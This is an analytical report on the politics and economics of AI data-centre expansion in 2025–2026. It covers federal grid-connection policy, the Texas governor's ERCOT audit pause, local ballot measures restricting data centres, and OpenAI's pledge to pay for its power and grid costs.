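That October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider national rules for connecting large loads to interstate power lines. He defined large loads as customers drawing more than 20 MW. States had largely controlled such connections, and some state regulators objected. Wright cited the rapid growth he expected in electricity demand, much of it from AI. He wanted faster connection studies for data centres that agree to cut consumption when power is short, and he wanted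 large customers to pay for all the grid upgrades they require.

A few days later OpenAI (2025) welcomed the move in a letter to the White House and called state-by-state processes one of the biggest barriers to powering AI. It also asked for a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year, about twice what American developers have recently built.

The federal government has also tried to protect other electricity customers from the cost of powering data centres. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged the grid operator PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power plants under 15-year contracts. Those companies, rather than households, would bear the cost if the expected data centres never opened. In March, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centres need.

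Members of Congress have so far only proposed federal limits on construction. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. According to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, Democrats have since won both houses on a campaign that backed curbs on construction. Trump can still veto their bills.

Britain's *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025 estimated that the country would need at least 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, about an eighth of the 50 GW that British developers have proposed. The government used this forecast to justify creating "AI Growth Zones" with quicker planning decisions and grid connections. By contrast, Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it feared that their growing electricity use, about 7 per cent of the national total by 2020, would conflict with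 its climate targets. It resumed approvals in 2022 with a small quota.

A forecast that is too high does more harm under some of these policies than others. Speeding up a permit does the public little harm if the developer never builds, but a power line built for a customer who never arrives can add to household bills for decades. Requiring data centres to pay for their own connections makes sense whether or not the forecasts are right, which may be why politicians of both parties support it.

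### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's utility regulator and the grid operator ERCOT to audit every data centre in the connection process before approving any more. Abbott (2026) mainly cited the 474 GW of connection requests before ERCOT, over five times the state's record demand. About 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. He also complained that some operators had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use. The audit was to cover each project's tax breaks, water supply, on-site power, noise controls and ultimate owners.

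Abbott's letter stopped only new approvals in the grid-connection process, although the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) announced that the audit had to finish before "any data center project moves forward". He acted without new legislation and set no end date. The law firm Gibson Dunn advises clients in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the directive "is not a moratorium on data center development". A project can lose its place in the current round of studies (Batch Zero) for giving ERCOT materially false information or failing to reply.

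Cobler (2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned to spot-check the 250 to 300 projects eligible for Batch Zero, and that Abbott's letter moved the checks to the front of the process and added questions (*Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT missed its August deadline for telling developers how it had classified their projects, but it did not ask to postpone the study results, which are due by 9 April 2027.

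Those 250 to 300 projects would need about 200 GW, of which officials thought 65 GW was the most likely to be built by 2032 (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). That is 14 per cent of the 474 GW that Abbott cited, almost the same as the 13 per cent of Texas data-centre requests that SemiAnalysis considers real. Abbott therefore based his warning about the grid on a total that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, doesn't expect to see. An inflated list is still a good reason for an audit, and ERCOT delayed its long-term demand forecast to include the projects it had verified.

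Abbott, who a year earlier had called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development, was also facing an election. A poll in late July put him only one percentage point ahead of his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa. She said the pause could last a single day and called for a moratorium until the state legislature met. The Texas director of the consumer group Public Citizen called the audit "another Band-Aid".

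Some of the industry supported the pause. Executives at Sempra, which owns the Texas utility Oncor, said that growing public opposition called for a durable solution (Penrod, 2026, *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*). Oncor has requests for nearly 300 GW. A utility can earn money from a connected data centre for decades, so it has reason to accept a short delay if that prevents a ban.

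BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost their developers up to $15 billion, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, puts the affected share of planned American capacity at 20 per cent. The maximum cost is about $0.3 billion per gigawatt, or 1 per cent of Epoch AI's typical price for a data centre. Developers could therefore afford a pause of months, though BloombergNEF warned that a longer pause would pose a greater risk to the Texas boom.

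Weber (2026) reported in *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* that ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December, after collecting information from possibly 400 or more large and medium-sized electricity users. On 18 November, Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that state environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-centre permits. Those permits are separate from grid connections, so a developer may now get a permit and still have to wait for ERCOT.

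Abbott will have left office by the time the study results are due. Hinojosa beat him in November after campaigning for a moratorium until lawmakers add protections for residents. She may struggle to pass a law because Democrats won the Texas House but not the state Senate. But Abbott held up hundreds of projects with a two-page letter, which shows that a governor can delay them without new legislation.

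### What voters decided in November

Early reports gave different totals for the local votes of 3 November. Herrera (2026), in *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem*, reported that voters had opposed data centres in 37 of 38 contests, the only ones for which the polling firm Redbud Consulting had complete counts at that point. Other reports counted only the measures that passed, which left out towns where voters had rejected a proposal in favour of data centres. Definitions also differ, and Redbud's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centres.

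The fullest count is 40 of 41, in ten states. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, and Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, both give that figure, which stays unofficial until counties certify their results. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Bonatesta's breakdown shows how much the 40 results differ:

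| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned some, such as large ones | 12 |
| Paused development for six months | 3 |
| Introduced zoning rules | 2 |
| Required a public vote on certain projects | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees | 1 |
| Refused a rezoning, a land use or terms for a developer | 6 |
| Gave non-binding advice against data centres | 9 |

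Only one in eight of these results was a complete ban, and nearly a quarter had no legal force. In *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, Gioino (2026) uses such differences to argue that voters wanted to limit data centres rather than reject them. The examples of three Ohio towns support this argument only in part.

Sunbury residents voted 79 to 21 per cent to ban data centres larger than 25 MW after Amazon proposed a $2 billion campus there. Many other towns chose the same threshold. With the chips used in Microsoft's Georgia data centre, a 25 MW site could have the computing power of roughly 24,000 H100s, about 3 per cent of the Georgia site's total. A local hospital or bank could still keep its servers in Sunbury, but the limit effectively bans the AI buildout there, because a leading AI developer would have no use for so small a site in training its largest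 models.

**Perry** now requires developers of very large data centres that want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees and meet noise limits. The measure won 87 per cent of the vote, a larger share than Sunbury's ban. A company with Amazon's credit could easily provide the guarantees, but a speculative developer without a tenant might not be able to.

**Grove City** chose to require a public vote on any project that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The result, 55 to 45 per cent, was the closest of the three. A developer can still build if residents approve, but buying land before they do would be risky, given how the other votes went.

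The 41 places were not a random sample of the country. In a September count of 38 measures, residents had put 31 on the ballot by petition, so most votes took place where opponents had already organised. But national polls also found majority opposition. *What the midterm results actually mean for the future of AI* (Minevich, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and an exit poll in which about three quarters of voters did.

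Opponents have had less success with statewide measures, which would matter more. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution would have banned data centres above 25 MW, but its supporters did not collect the required 413,487 signatures by July. They now hope to put it to voters in November 2027.

### OpenAI's pledge and its plans for 2027

Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment that its future American campuses need. It also promised to provide financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers do not pay if OpenAI delays, shrinks or cancels a project. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* calls the promises a National Community Compact. OpenAI also said it would publish each site's water and electricity use, reduce consumption when the grid is strained, and stop asking public officials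 to sign broad non-disclosure agreements.

According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, OpenAI says it was working on the pledges before the votes. The timing suggests a reaction to the votes, but OpenAI's account is plausible because it had made the central promise, to pay for power and grid upgrades, in January. Anthropic made a similar promise in February, and Google made one for a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming on the same day as OpenAI's announcement.

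The pledge covers much less than OpenAI's buildout. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) notes that it applies to campuses the company owns and operates. That excludes rented capacity, including the Ohio campus, and makes the Georgia campus the clearest example of one that is covered. But OpenAI has made separate local commitments in both states. At times of high demand, Georgia Power can cut its deliveries to the Georgia campus by up to 1,000 MW, nearly a third of the planned supply.

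OpenAI also asked state regulators to demand similar guarantees from all large electricity customers. This would protect residents no matter who built the data centre, and stop rivals from undercutting OpenAI by promising less. Requiring large guarantees would be hardest on small developers, some of which compete with OpenAI's partners for land and power.

The day after the pledge, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would go ahead with its American expansion. She told CNBC that her concern was "how do we keep investing to meet customer demand" (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026). But news reports after the election said people inside OpenAI were discussing whether to lower their expectations for 2027 capacity.

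These accounts can all be true. Friar gave no number or date, so her statement would hold even if OpenAI built half as much next year as it had planned. Large sites take so long to build that most of OpenAI's capacity for 2027 must already be under construction. Late buildings and the missing gas pipeline in New Mexico are enough to explain a lower figure for that year, even if OpenAI is as confident in demand as before. The accounts would conflict if OpenAI had also cut the compute spending it expects by 2030, but nothing reported so far suggests that it has.

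Investors and grid planners should still give the reported discussion some weight. Friar has strong reasons to reassure lenders and suppliers, while OpenAI would get no obvious benefit if a lower internal forecast leaked. However, the report describes only a discussion, which may end with no change.

### Nvidia and Meta

Nvidia is turning towards refitting small existing facilities, according to Hess (2026), in *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies*. A building that already has power and suitable zoning may not need a public vote, and a small one can stay under a 25 MW limit. This approach suits inference better than large training runs because companies can divide inference among many sites. Replacing a one-gigawatt campus would take 40 sites of 25 MW, each with its own lease, cooling and staff.

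In November, residents of Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 people, voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's plan to build a data centre there. Meta intends to spend $1 billion on the project, which could reach 1.4 GW, though a site that size would cost far more. The officials lost their posts even though Meta had already begun answering its critics. In late 2025 it ran television advertisements about the benefits of its data centre in Altoona, Iowa, and it was already paying for new power plants in Louisiana. The recall doesn't cancel Meta's plans, but it gives officials in other towns reason to fear for their own jobs if they approve a data centre.

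### Jobs, tax revenue and China

Supporters of data centres say these votes will deprive communities of work and income. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) argues that the company's campuses create jobs and bring in local revenue. In 2025, OpenAI told the government that a large buildout would revive regions in industrial decline and that modernising the grid would lower household bills.

The jobs argument for data centres is strongest during construction, when a large campus can employ thousands of electricians, pipe fitters and other workers. A finished data centre needs far fewer people for its size than a factory. OpenAI has promised to publish the number of jobs it expects at each campus and report on hiring every year, which would let residents compare the two.

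Tax revenue is a stronger argument for data centres where local governments keep most of it. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centres, which provide more than a third of the county's general revenue and help keep residents' property taxes down. Yet the county's board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

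Whether the claim about household bills is true depends on who pays for the grid. A large customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed cost of existing lines, but can raise them if the utility has to build new lines or buy scarce power. That is why Abbott told regulators in June, two months before the pause, to make data centres pay in full for the infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026).

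Nationally, supporters argue that America could lose its lead in AI to China, which added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about eight times as much as the United States. Minevich calls this view "too alarmist" because America still leads in chips, capital and talent. He has the better case for the next few years, because Chinese chip makers are too far behind Nvidia to close the gap during an American delay of several months. China's advantage in electricity would matter much more if China began mass-producing advanced chips while American developers were still waiting for grid connections.

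### Slower, dearer or elsewhere?

Minevich expects the votes to cause an "AI slowdown, at least for now". He cites analysts who think 10 to 15 GW of planned capacity "may never come online" by 2027. But many announced projects were never likely to open, so the votes can't be the only cause of the shortfall.

According to Data Center Watch, a research project that Herrera cites, local opposition disrupted at least 45 American projects worth about $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At Epoch AI's typical $30 billion per gigawatt, that is about 2.3 GW, or more if the $68 billion excludes chips. At that rate, opponents would disrupt about 9 GW a year. Disruption includes delays, though, and a company that loses one site usually has another in reserve. In Hubbard, Ohio, where a ban won 76 per cent of the vote, the mayor says a proposed 300 MW project is dead, but any customer the developer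 had will still want that capacity somewhere.

Gioino's view that the votes have made building more expensive fits the companies' behaviour better. The companies are offering to pay for power plants, guarantees and quieter equipment, and they can afford to. If paying for its own grid upgrades and power plants raised a company's electricity price from 6 to 9 cents a kilowatt-hour, running a gigawatt of computing all year would cost about $260 million more. That is 3 per cent of the annual cost, which Epoch AI puts at $8.5 billion.

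Agreeing to use less power at busy times would cost even less. Minevich cites an estimate from Duke University that the existing American grid could supply about 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent, which is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours. A gigawatt data centre would lose about $21 million of computing a year this way. The estimate covers total supply but not bottlenecks on particular power lines, so the grid could probably supply less than 76 GW, but flexibility clearly costs little compared with waiting years for a connection.

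No company can build a gigawatt campus in Sunbury at any price unless voters change their minds, and Gioino reports that Ohio already has 125 local moratoriums. Baron Fung, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro, expects the overall buildout to continue with delays, as companies move some projects and pay more of the costs. Moving within the United States is the easiest option while most of the country has no ban, but it becomes much harder if large states adopt bans. The issue also no longer divides neatly by party. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican who ran for governor of Ohio, had also promised a moratorium until the legislature acted.

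Singapore's pause on new data centres is a precedent for relocation abroad. During the pause, developers turned to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, and the fifth-largest site by power in Epoch AI's data is now in Johor Bahru. The move was easy because Johor had land and power within a few dozen kilometres of their customers. American companies have no equally convenient neighbour for campuses of several gigawatts, and they need a licence from the American government to send the most advanced chips to some countries, including those in the Gulf.

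There is little sign yet that American opposition is driving projects overseas. Oracle told investors in September that it had developments in several countries, so "all of our eggs are not in a single basket", but it had chosen those sites before the votes. OpenAI paused its projects in Britain and Norway this year. Musk wrote on election night that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now", though his largest working site is still in Memphis.

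The most likely effect before 2028 is therefore higher costs and delays of months, because the sites due to open by then mostly have their land and permits. The effect in 2029 and 2030 could be much larger, because developers have not yet secured many of the sites they will need. That later effect depends less on towns such as Sunbury than on what the new Texas government does with the 65 GW that ERCOT thinks is most likely to be built.
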